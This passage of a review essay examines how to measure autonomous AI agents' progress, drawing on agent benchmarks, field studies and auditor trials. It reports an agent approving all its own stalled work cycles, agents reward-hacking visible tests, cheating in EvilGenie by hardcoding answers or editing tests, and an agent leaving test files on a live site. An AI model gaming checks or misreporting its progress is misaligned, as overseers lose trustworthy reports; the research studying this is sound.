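| Instruction at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Gate that rejects completion, so the agent rechecks its own work | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate critic that runs its own checks | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Having the agent recheck its own work is expensive because the main model runs for many more steps. The critic was a cheaper model, and it gave the agent a specific fault to fix. In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern for log lines that contain a date and an IP address. It tested its pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the agent corrected the pattern.

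In another run, the same coding model found the same fault by itself after a gate had blocked it from finishing. The fault could therefore be found without the critic, though using the critic was cheaper on average. Showing the critic the agent's record, rather than only the task and the changes, gave better results on Terminal-Bench but worse results on a set of visual tasks. A critic that can run the work depends less on what the agent wrote about it.

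Checks can also cause damage. One agent that was told to recheck its work published test files to a website's live branches and left them there. It failed a task it had passed without the recheck.

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks partly by how well the models did without extra checks, to leave room for both gains and losses. The gains may therefore differ on the full benchmarks. Their results fit the control task, since the evidence in most programming work is in the files. A critic that ran the sign-up site would still not have learned how visitors respond to it.

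### Counting to one hundred

An outside measurement can decide when an agent may stop, or it can guide the agent's work before that point. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, compared these uses with PushBench, a benchmark of tasks that require a stated number of items. In the main set of 36 tasks, an agent searches one of three open-source code projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 items that fit a description, such as its test or documentation files. If $D_t$ is the set of different items the agent has submitted by step $t$, and $V(x)$ is 1 when the verifier accepts item $x$, then

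$$\Phi_t = \left|\{x \in D_t : V(x) = 1\}\right|$$

Submitting an item twice adds nothing. Finding one more file is fairly easy, so a failure usually means that the agent lost track or stopped too soon.

Cai and colleagues ran the same tasks under different controllers, which are programs that sit between the model and its tools. The standard controller carries out whatever the model requests. A gated controller does too, except that it blocks the agent from finishing or turning to the user while Φ is below the target. A tracking controller has the same gate, and it also keeps a list of submitted items, removes duplicates, and moves on to the next unseen page when the model repeats a search. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by agents built with LangGraph. In the last row, the agent has the standard controller and a general memory of its earlier actions and observations.

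| Controller | gpt-4.1-mini | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.3 | 30.6 | 16.7 |
| Gated | 2.8 | 38.9 | 22.2 |
| Tracking | 72.2 | 72.2 | 77.8 |
| Standard with general memory | 5.6 | 47.2 | 72.2 |

For gpt-4.1, the gate added 8.3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.8 to 22.2, so it may have had no effect. The tracking controller added 41.7 points, with an interval from 27.8 to 58.3.

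The gate achieved little because premature stopping was often not the main problem. With the standard controller, gpt-4.1-mini never stopped early, and about 92 percent of its runs used up all their steps. The newer gpt-5.4 stopped early in 58 percent of its runs, but blocking those exits raised its success rate by only about 6 points, probably because many of its later submissions were repeats.

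The tracking controller also does part of the agent's bookkeeping. When Cai and colleagues gave gpt-4.1 a controller with only the duplicate filter, the duplicates disappeared, but the agent completed no more tasks than with the gate. Keeping a record of the pages already searched raised completion to 44.4 percent, and adding the duplicate filter brought no further gain. The remaining 27.8 points came from a store of items that had turned up in searches but had not yet been submitted. Much of the improvement therefore came from this bookkeeping, and displaying Φ alone would probably not have achieved it.

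Another test makes this more likely. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with gpt-5.4 could ask for the verified count whenever they wanted. Each completed seven of nine tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine that required 100. A checklist of accepted items and the number remaining didn't improve either result. Newer models may manage 100 items, but these agents usually failed to, even with a reliable count available throughout.

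In the main tasks, the verifier was outside the agent's control under every controller, so the comparison tests how to use a measurement, not whether it has to be independent. However, gpt-5.4 with general memory came close to the tracking controller, which suggests that a strong model with good notes can do without an outside tracker, though memory did not help the weakest model.

A second set of tasks required small pieces of work, such as checking a data file or repairing its description, each with its own checker. The standard and gated controllers completed none of these tasks with any model. A controller that tracked the backlog and sent the agent back to unfinished items completed 50.0 percent with gpt-4.1-mini, 29.2 percent with gpt-4.1 and 25.0 percent with gpt-5.4. These gains depend on a very weak starting point. On a similar set of coding tasks, the standard and gated controllers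 again completed nothing, while the ready-made coding agent Aider completed 91.7 percent with or without the backlog tracker. A company that already uses a good coding agent shouldn't expect such a large gain from adding the tracker.

### When the evidence rules are too strict

The workflow in *LoopSkill* gave the model more bookkeeping, whereas the tracking controllers took it away. One model assigns a task, a second edits the code, and a third reviews the result. Only a separate program, the gateway, may record a step as complete. It accepts a report only if the identifiers of the task, the assignment, the patch, the evidence files and the current version of the record all agree. This prevents some mistakes, such as counting the review of an old patch as the review of a new one with the same filename. To finish, the workflow must also confirm that the timer that keeps starting new work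 has stopped.

*LoopSkill* compared this workflow with an ordinary coding agent, and with an agent plus a reviewer, on 20 software repairs. Each setup had 1,800 seconds per repair, and hidden tests scored the patches. The ordinary agent produced 14 correct patches out of 20, the agent with a reviewer 11 out of 19, and the full workflow 7 out of 19. Two runs had no valid score and are excluded from these totals. The ordinary agent solved every task that the full workflow solved, and six that the workflow did not.

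None of the workflow's 19 scored runs reached the final step, although seven had a correct patch. Anyone relying on the gateway's record would have counted these seven successful repairs as unfinished. The workflow certified no faulty patch as finished because it certified no patches at all, so this result, like the outside gate's zero, is not evidence of how well it would recognise bad work.

Few of the blocked runs failed because of code quality. In eight, the report and the patch did not match in the form the gateway required. Six failed while setting up the task and its identifiers, three could not confirm whether an assignment had arrived, and two broke other rules. The models had to copy long identifiers, choose between several kinds of checksum, and fill in exact field names, and a small mistake in any of these could block a good patch.

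The gateway checks that a report belongs to a particular patch, not that the patch works. The workflow gains some independence because a program separate from the agent keeps the record, but it does not measure whether the agent met the goal. The hidden tests did measure this, and the gateway had no access to them. A much simpler gate that ran a few good tests might have been more useful, although it would not have caught a mix-up between two patches.

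Everyone had the same time limit, so time spent on paperwork left less for the repair. Even useful checks can take up time needed for repairs. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the critic correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled task, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished a repair. An operator who adds a checker without extending the time limit has to leave the agent enough time to act on what the checker finds.

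The figures from *LoopSkill* are exploratory. The study was cut from a planned 140 runs to 60 after interim results were known, so its comparisons are unsuitable for deciding which arrangement is best. Half an hour is also short for a workflow meant for long projects with interruptions. The diagnosis of the blocked runs is more convincing than the success rates, because it identifies steps that ordinary software can do without error. *LoopSkill* proposes keeping the identity checks and having software fill in the identifiers, checksums and file paths, while the model decides how to repair the code. A new study would have to test whether the redesigned workflow finishes its runs.

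## Field evidence from software teams, firms and auditors

Park and Choi's experiment grew out of a failure on a live website. They describe a consumer web service that ran an autonomous agent for 61 cycles over about six weeks. The agent judged each cycle from its own transcript, under a rule to accept any cycle that produced a new way of analysing the situation. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same six weeks, recorded visitors, sign-ups, payments and search-engine indexing stayed flat or at zero.

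The agent recognised that the work had stalled, but its acceptance rule did not take this into account. The agent wrote about the stagnation, which could count as another new analysis under the rule, and carried on.

The rule then changed so that a separate process read the outside records. It rejected a cycle if the records showed nothing and the agent had no evidence of work that might change them, such as a saved code change or a live web page. The process wrote each rejection to a file that the agent had to read at the start of the next cycle. In the cycles that followed, the agent turned from analysis to releasing things.

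Park and Choi don't report that visitors or sign-ups rose afterwards, so the case doesn't show that the new rule solved the problem. The rule accepted saved code changes as evidence, but these are activity too, and the agent may have produced whatever the current rule rewarded, as it had before. Six weeks may also be too short for good work on a website to bring in visitors. This is a single anonymised case with no comparison group, and Park and Choi offer it only as motivation for their controlled test.

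### A shop and its profits

Progress is easier to measure in a shop, where the goal is profit. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and the safety-evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

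In the second phase, the agent had newer models and more tools, including software for keeping track of customers. It also ran shops in New York and London. Anthropic plotted the combined profit of all the shops and found that weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared.

Profit shows whether sales made or lost money, which a count of sales can't do. Suppose the agent buys a cube for 50 dollars and sells it for 15. It has made one more sale and pleased a customer, but the shop is 35 dollars poorer. If someone other than the agent keeps the books from payments and suppliers' invoices, the agent can't improve the figures by describing the week favourably.

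The profit figures don't show what caused the improvement, because Anthropic kept changing the system throughout the phase. A combined figure can also hide one shop that loses money. And some problems don't appear in the profits until they cost money. The Decoder reports that legal hurdles and manipulation by customers were still problems in the profitable phase.

### More code than software

Most field evidence concerns people who work with AI, not agents working on their own. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer saves work in small bundles called commits, then opens a pull request to propose adding a set of changes to the main project. A release is a numbered version that users can install.

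Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for tools that complete lines of code and for agents that work alongside the developer.

| What they counted | Code completion (%) | Agent alongside the developer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2 | 741.3 |
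| Files changed | 50.8 | 187.0 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 |

With the agents, developers appear eight times as productive when measured by lines of code, but they produce only a fifth more releases.

The study's main comparison is between a 180 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases. The commit figure includes agents that work on their own, but the release figure doesn't, because those agents can't publish a release directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140 percent, still far more than releases.

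Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate all these numbers. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a rise of about 23 percent. The rise for AI agents is much larger.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps collected roughly as many ratings in total during their first three months in 2025 as in 2024, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79 to 86 percent. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data exclude software that companies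 write for their own use.

### A target of twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there over 28 months.

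Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise would have happened without AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. Part of that estimate grows with accumulated use, which may partly reflect productive developers using AI more rather than AI raising their output.

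The evidence suggests that people did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as may happen when a count becomes a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks are good evidence that developers did more work, but as He and colleagues point out, they don't measure what the added code accomplished. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The company's target count included the added code but didn't reflect the drop in human review. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality probably didn't collapse suddenly, though slower damage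 could go unnoticed for longer.

It is possible to estimate how much a rise in code output is worth, given some assumptions. In July, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. In the simplest version of its model, if coding took a share $\beta$ of people's time before AI, an $M$-fold rise in code output raises their overall productivity by a factor of

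$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If coding took 30 percent of their time (an illustrative figure), producing eight times as much code would make them $8^{0.3}$, or about 1.9, times as productive. METR notes that the result depends little on how easily coding can substitute for other work. With the same 30 percent, it stays between about 1.8 and 1.9 whether substitution is fairly hard or fairly easy. But the model treats all code as equally valuable, so 1.9 is too high if the new code is wordier or less useful.

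### Feeling faster and being faster

METR had already run a randomised trial of whether AI saves time, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, a developer would believe they had spent 80 minutes when they had spent 119.

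The developers reported the task times themselves, so the study compared two kinds of self-report, not a self-report with an outside measurement. They could say reasonably well how long a finished task had taken, but to estimate how much time AI had saved, they also had to know how long the same task would have taken without it, which nobody had observed. The coin flip supplied that comparison. For the same reason, an operator might trust an agent's report of a specific reading, such as "0 of 10 records pass", more than its opinion that things are going well.

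The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is likely larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Time per task had been a good measure when people did one thing at a time, but some developers now ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

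### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The strongest field evidence for the independence claim comes from factories. In Gujarat, India, certain highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report by a private environmental auditor, whom they normally choose and pay themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

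For these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff with no tie to the plant returned to remeasure some of the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with those repeat measurements.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the true share was 59 percent. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. Plants in the treatment group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

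The ordinary auditor nominally meets the goal claim, since its job is to measure the plant's emissions. It is also a separate firm with its own instruments. But the plant can influence the reading through the fee it pays as well as through its emissions, so the auditor fails the causal condition for independence. A company that buys its agent and the agent's judge from the same supplier may have reason to worry about this, even if the judge is a different model.

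Because the trial changed the assignment, the payment and the checking together, it can't show how much each contributed. Its results also reflect enforcement as well as accurate numbers. Plants had a reason to pollute less because a regulator could act on the reports. The regulator was most likely to punish extreme violations, which would explain why the worst polluters improved most.

### Teachers and cameras

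Another trial in India seems to point the other way, because it monitored an activity and progress toward the goal improved. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied small rural schools in Rajasthan that each had a single teacher, so a school was closed if its teacher stayed at home.

In half of the schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the beginning and end of each day, using a camera whose date and time the teacher couldn't alter. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and showed enough children. The teacher's pay depended on the number of days that counted. In the other schools, teachers received a fixed salary.

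Unannounced visits found teachers absent 42 percent of the time in the ordinary schools and 21 percent of the time in those with cameras. Children in the camera schools therefore had a teacher on about a third more days, and their test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. Teachers who were present were no more likely than before to be teaching, so the gain came from the additional days and not from better lessons. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan estimate that teachers responded to the pay and hardly at all to the monitoring itself.

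The cameras independently measured an activity. The children's learning improved even though nobody's salary depended on it, so the goal claim does not always hold. The researchers still needed the tests to find out that the cameras had worked.

### When a shortage of activity is the problem

These results are consistent if activity is a useful signal of progress when too little activity is what limits progress. Students could not be taught when their teacher was absent, so absence was the obstacle and better attendance helped. At the software company, AI had made code plentiful but people's time to review it was still scarce, so another pull request was a weaker sign of finished, reliable software than it had once been.

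Demirer and colleagues' model of software production puts numbers on this. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. With the values they fitted to the code-completion tools, and human effort held constant, multiplying the earlier stage's output by $A$ multiplies the next stage's output by

$$\left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

| Output of the earlier stage | Output of the next stage |
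|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 0.27 times |
| Half as much | 0.54 times |
| Unchanged | 1 |
| Twice as much | 1.43 times |
| Ten times as much | 1.59 times |

Cutting the earlier output in half nearly halves the result, but multiplying it by ten adds only 59 percent, and no increase can add more than that. A sharp fall in activity is therefore a good reason for alarm, while a sharp rise is weak evidence of progress. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylized, and the exact figures shouldn't be applied to other work. But the same asymmetry is likely wherever one input can't easily replace another.

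An input can also stop limiting results. Once every teacher comes to school every day, the camera can't raise attendance any further, and better results have to come from the lessons. An operator can test whether activity is limiting an agent's progress by giving some runs twice the usual number of steps and comparing their final Φ with that of normal runs. More activity clearly wouldn't help the database agent, since another four hundred refused saves would repair nothing.

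### From people to software agents

The size of these effects probably won't carry over to agents. Auditors and teachers changed their behaviour because they wanted to be paid. An agent isn't paid, and if it keeps no memory of earlier runs, it has no record that someone caught a false report last week. Randomly rechecking its reports would still catch some errors, but it wouldn't deter the agent as it seems to have deterred the auditors unless the results also feed into the agent's training or instructions.

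The auditor trial's lesson about who selects the measurer does apply to agents. If a manager tries five judge models on an agent's work and keeps the one that approves the most, the manager has chosen a lenient auditor, even though none of the models has a stake in the result. The trial also suggests remeasuring a random sample of results as a precaution, which is often affordable when a full outside measurement isn't.

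The teacher trial has a narrower use for agents. A person may stay away from work for many reasons, but a running agent usually keeps producing steps, so inactivity rarely holds it back. The exceptions are agents that have crashed or are waiting for something outside their control.

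## When a goal measurement misleads

A camera that recorded only attendance was a good enough measure in the Rajasthan schools. A measurement of the goal itself can still lead an operator to the wrong decision, even if it is accurate and the agent cannot alter it.

### Useful steps that score nothing

Some early planning programs split a goal into parts and achieved the parts one at a time. Gerald Sussman described a small problem, the Sussman anomaly, on which this method fails. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent may move only one block at a time, and the block must have nothing on top of it.

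Let Φ be the fraction of the two conditions "A is on B" and "B is on C" that hold. The table compares the best plan with one that starts by putting B on C.

| Move | Best plan | Φ | Plan that starts with B on C | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | C to the table | 0 | B onto C | 0.5 |
| 2 | B onto C | 0.5 | B back to the table | 0 |
| 3 | A onto B | 1 | C to the table | 0 |
| 4 | | | B onto C | 0.5 |
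| 5 | | | A onto B | 1 |

The goal-deltas of the best plan are 0, +0.5 and +0.5. Putting B on C first scores +0.5 immediately, but it leaves A under two blocks, so the agent has to undo the move.

A gate that accepts only rises in Φ, like the outside gate on the sign-up site, does more harm here than wasting two moves. It rejects moving C to the table, because Φ stays at 0, and accepts moving B onto C. Then only B is free to move, and moving it lowers Φ, so the run stays at 0.5 forever. Park and Choi acknowledge that such a gate could block searches that must get worse before they get better. The gate would also reject refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does.

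The gate works if it evaluates two moves at a time, since "C to the table, then B onto C" raises Φ by 0.5. Lengthening the stall rule's window to two moves likewise keeps it from interrupting the best plan. But an agent that began by moving B onto C doesn't exceed its early score of 0.5 until move 5. A two-move window raises an alarm at move 3, when the agent makes the move it should have started with. A four-move window avoids that alarm but, as longer windows usually do, takes longer to detect an aimless agent.

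Another remedy is to add milestones. If "nothing is on A" becomes a third condition, moving C to the table earns a third of the score, but so does putting B on C, and the two opening moves tie. To break the tie, the evaluator has to credit the conditions in order: C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, each counting only if the earlier ones hold. Starting with B on C then earns nothing. However, the evaluator can write this list only by solving the puzzle first. On a larger task, an agent that finds a different valid route may get no credit until the end.

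The evaluator could also measure the distance left, meaning the fewest moves that would complete the tower. That distance starts at 3, falls to 2 if the agent moves C to the table, and rises to 4 if it puts B on C, so this measure is right about both opening moves. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, and a program can find the distances by trying them all. Nobody can list every state that an agent and a customer database might reach, so the evaluator would have to estimate the distance there. Setlur and colleagues estimate something similar by finishing a problem many times from the same point, but that requires a task that software can restart, so it would not suit an agent that emails real customers.

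### Learning before anything moves

Research often consists of long periods in which nothing changes except what the agent knows, such as the fifty minutes it may need to discover the missing country code.

Information theory offers a way to credit this. If an agent gives each possible explanation $i$ a probability $p_i$, its uncertainty in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the information gain of a step is the fall in $H$. Suppose the agent considers eight explanations for the refused saves equally likely, which makes $H$ equal to 3 bits. A trial save that rules out four of them leaves 2 bits, so the agent has gained 1 bit while Φ stayed at 0. Two more such tests would identify the cause.

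The formula can count a useful discovery as a loss. Suppose the agent assigns a 90 percent probability to the postcode's format being the cause and 10 percent to the missing country code, which is the true cause. Its uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. A surprising test result moves both probabilities to 50 percent, which raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. The agent appears to have lost about half a bit, although it has found a reason to doubt a false belief. An evaluator who knows the true cause can instead measure how far the agent's probability for that cause has risen. Here it rose from 10 to 50 percent, a gain of about 2.3 bits. The evaluator of a benchmark may know the true cause, but in real research nobody knows it until the work is over.

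Both calculations need the agent's probabilities, and a language model has no stored list of them that an outside process can read. An operator can ask the agent for them, but the answer is a self-report, so a progress measure based on information gain is usually not independent of the agent's reports.

An outside observer can still measure part of what an agent knows. Before each trial save, the agent could predict whether the database will accept it, and a separate process could score the predictions. An agent that has understood the rule should also predict correctly for records the operator picks. This works only for questions whose answers software can check soon.

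When an agent is searching for something, the operator might track how much of the search space it has covered. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 files, ruling out 600 of them gives about 1.3 bits of information about its location. But an outside process can usually confirm only that the agent opened the files, which is activity. The agent may open a file and miss the fault in it. To find out how often that happens, the operator could plant a few known faults and count how many the agent reports.

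In the website deployment that Park and Choi describe, the rule for accepting work depended on how long the outside records had been flat. Once that period passed a threshold, analysis alone no longer satisfied the rule. The agent had to release something meant to attract users, improve the product in a way that held up against outside test personas, or refer a decision upward. This rule leaves time for research but limits how much of it an operator pays for. Their controlled experiment did not test the rule. There is no formula for the threshold, and a hard problem may need longer than any limit the operator sets in advance.

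### An independent reading of the wrong thing

In one cycle of the sign-up experiment, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The judge, which had no access to that count, rejected the edit because it would only add unverified sign-ups.

Most site owners would probably agree with the judge, because false or mistyped addresses bring in no customers. The count was accurate, and the agent could change it only through the site, so the independence claim held. The problem was what the simulator counted. Park and Choi disclose the case but still score it as a wrongly rejected gain. If it were scored as a correct rejection, the judge would have wrongly rejected two of seven real gains rather than three of eight.

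They suggest using several signals and adjusting counts for quality. The site could count only confirmed addresses, or users who come back after a week. But each new measure has its own gaps, which somebody has to foresee. The judge needed no special rule about email verification because it had a general idea of what sign-ups are for. An operator could use both the count and the judge, and send an edit to a person whenever the count rises but the judge objects. This would have led to three reviews in the judge's eighteen cycles. The reviewer would have caught the removal of the email check in one, and could have overruled the judge in the other two.

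The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs because a measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so whatever scores highest is usually not as good as its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Bayes' rule can often correct for this. If half of the variation in scores is unrelated to the goal, an edit that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only about 10 points better than a typical edit.

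In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Cutting a page from 400 words to 80 may bring in users, but an agent that keeps cutting will end up with a page that no longer explains what the site offers. Data from ordinary pages would do little to reveal this problem, because none of them are that short.

Causal failure arises when something else produces both the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. Likewise, in the email case, sign-ups and customers normally rise together because interest in the product produces both, but removing the confirmation step adds sign-ups without adding interest.

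In the adversarial case, a goal measurement misleads because the agent manipulates it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says that no such manipulation was expected in its experiments because the models were too weak, and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

Programming has the same problem when people rely on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build whole programs against visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents got almost full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores were lower and varied widely. The gap tended to grow with program size and shrink with model ability, but even the strongest models had one. Letting agents work longer did not reliably close it.

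Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. Some of the gap may be ordinary failure, since an agent can build each part in good faith but be bad at joining them. Either way, an operator who relies on the visible score will think the program is closer to completion than it is.

Holding back a second set of tests is sensible, but writing them takes work, and they remain useful only while nobody uses them to choose between agents.

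### Outcomes that arrive late or move for other reasons

Sign-ups on a real website vary from day to day. Suppose a site gets 100 sign-ups on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15, and an edit raises the average to 105. The site gets 112 sign-ups the day before the edit and 98 the day after. A gate that compares those two days registers a loss of 14 and rejects the edit, even though it raised the average.

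With this much variation, comparing one day before an edit with one day after gets the direction of the change wrong about 41 percent of the time. Averaging over 30 days on each side lowers the risk to about 10 percent, and reaching 5 percent takes 49 days on each side. An agent that makes an edit every hour would need more than three months of data to judge a single edit.

Park and Choi mention gates that use an interval estimate, which accept an edit only when the whole range of plausible effects is favourable. With 49 days on each side, a gate that requires 95 percent confidence would accept a worthless edit only 5 percent of the time, but it would accept the real gain of five sign-ups only about half the time. An operator who can easily undo mistakes may prefer a looser gate.

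It is better to show both versions at the same time, each to a random half of the visitors. Weekends, holidays and a mention in a newspaper then affect both versions alike. In the example, if visitors' individual decisions produce a standard deviation of about 10 sign-ups a day and the rest of the variation affects both versions equally, a side-by-side test reaches the 5 percent risk in about 45 days instead of 98. It also avoids crediting the agent with outcomes that other people cause, as a before-and-after comparison would.

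The company with the faulty records cannot run two live databases side by side, but it can record which account made each change and leave out a colleague's manual repairs when measuring the agent's progress. This is harder when both of them repair the same records. If the agent fills in the country codes and the colleague corrects the cities, neither set of changes would have made the records valid alone, so any division of the credit is a convention.

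Delay is another difficulty. A search engine may take weeks to list a new page, and by then the agent has changed the site many times. In the meantime, the operator can use a quicker signal, such as whether the page loads and allows search engines to read it. That signal is an untested proxy until the operator can check how well it predicted visitors.

### When the agent does well and is blocked

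An agent may also do everything right and find that the product is sold out. Its goal-delta is then zero, the same as for an agent that searched for the wrong product. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) addresses this with a verifier, built on a language model, that examines an agent's finished run on websites and gives it two scores.

The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process score is the points the agent earned divided by the points it could have earned, counting only criteria that apply. For example, if the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic ones are unavailable, only one of the two criteria counts. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page for which it has no password gets full process credit and an outcome score of 0.

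The process score depends on what the agent could control. It drops when the agent chooses the wrong product, claims success without evidence or gives up after one failed attempt, but not when the agent runs into a login wall, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant. An unrequested purchase, such as a warranty, lowers the process score and nearly always makes the outcome a failure.

A process score could easily end up rewarding plausible effort, and several parts of the design reduce this risk. The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores them together tends to fit them to what the agent did. It checks every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and where the screenshots contradict the agent's account, it goes by the screenshots. The criteria are also meant to be separate, so that the agent loses points for an early mistake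 only once.

The verifier scored GPT-5 as successful on process in 63.5 percent of 597 runs on a set of web tasks, and on outcome in 39.9 percent. So in at least 23.6 percent of the runs, the agent passed on process without achieving the user's goal. The agent may not have been blocked in all of these runs. In the human labels that Rosset and colleagues collected on another benchmark, a process score of 0.8 was enough for success. If the verifier used the same threshold, an agent could pass despite a small mistake of its own.

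They checked the verifier against people on two sets of runs. When judging outcomes, it rarely accepted a run that people considered a failure (1 percent in one set and 8 percent in the other), but it rejected nearly a third of the runs that people considered successful. In the set with at least two annotators for every run, Cohen's kappa between the verifier and the people was 0.58 for outcome and 0.43 for process, about the same as the agreement among the people themselves (0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process). People often disagree about whether an agent acted well, and they disagree about this more than about whether it succeeded.

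The outcome score shows that the customer still has no blueberries, and the process score helps the operator decide whether to change the agent or give it a password. Averaging the two scores would hide this information, because a blocked agent with a perfect process and a careless agent that got lucky might end up with the same number.

A verifier may also not know enough to tell whether a failure was within the agent's control. The database agent's four hundred refused saves are its own fault if it has permission to add country codes, but otherwise somebody else has to act. A verifier that sees only the refusals can't always tell whether the agent has that permission.

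### When reading the work is enough

For some tasks, a separate measurement may add little to what a good reader can find in the work. In Park and Choi's control task, the judge had the exact requirements and all the files, and it made no errors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports a similar result for programming contests, though on a narrower question.

Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 difficult problems in folders where it was easy to cheat. An agent could write the expected answers into its program, read them from the test file, or change the tests. They kept up to ten tests per problem hidden and also asked language models to read each problem and its solution and look for cheating. People reviewed the flagged cases.

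On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. The hidden tests added little. They wrongly flagged four honest solutions that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case, and they passed three of Claude Code's solutions that relied on shortcuts and did not solve the general problem.

The evidence is limited because the judges were compared on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating among 308 solutions. Nobody read all the solutions that passed every check, so the figures would not include undetected cheating. The judges also did worse on the few problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where what counted as cheating was often debatable.

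EvilGenie's judge checked for cheating, not whether the program worked. On the clear problems, 35 percent of Claude Code's solutions and 21 percent of Codex's were wrong but involved no cheating. Correctly finding no cheating in these solutions gives the operator no reason to think the task is complete. The visible tests measured the goal, and the judge checked that the agent had not gamed them. The result supports using a judge to audit a measurement more than it supports using a judge in place of one.

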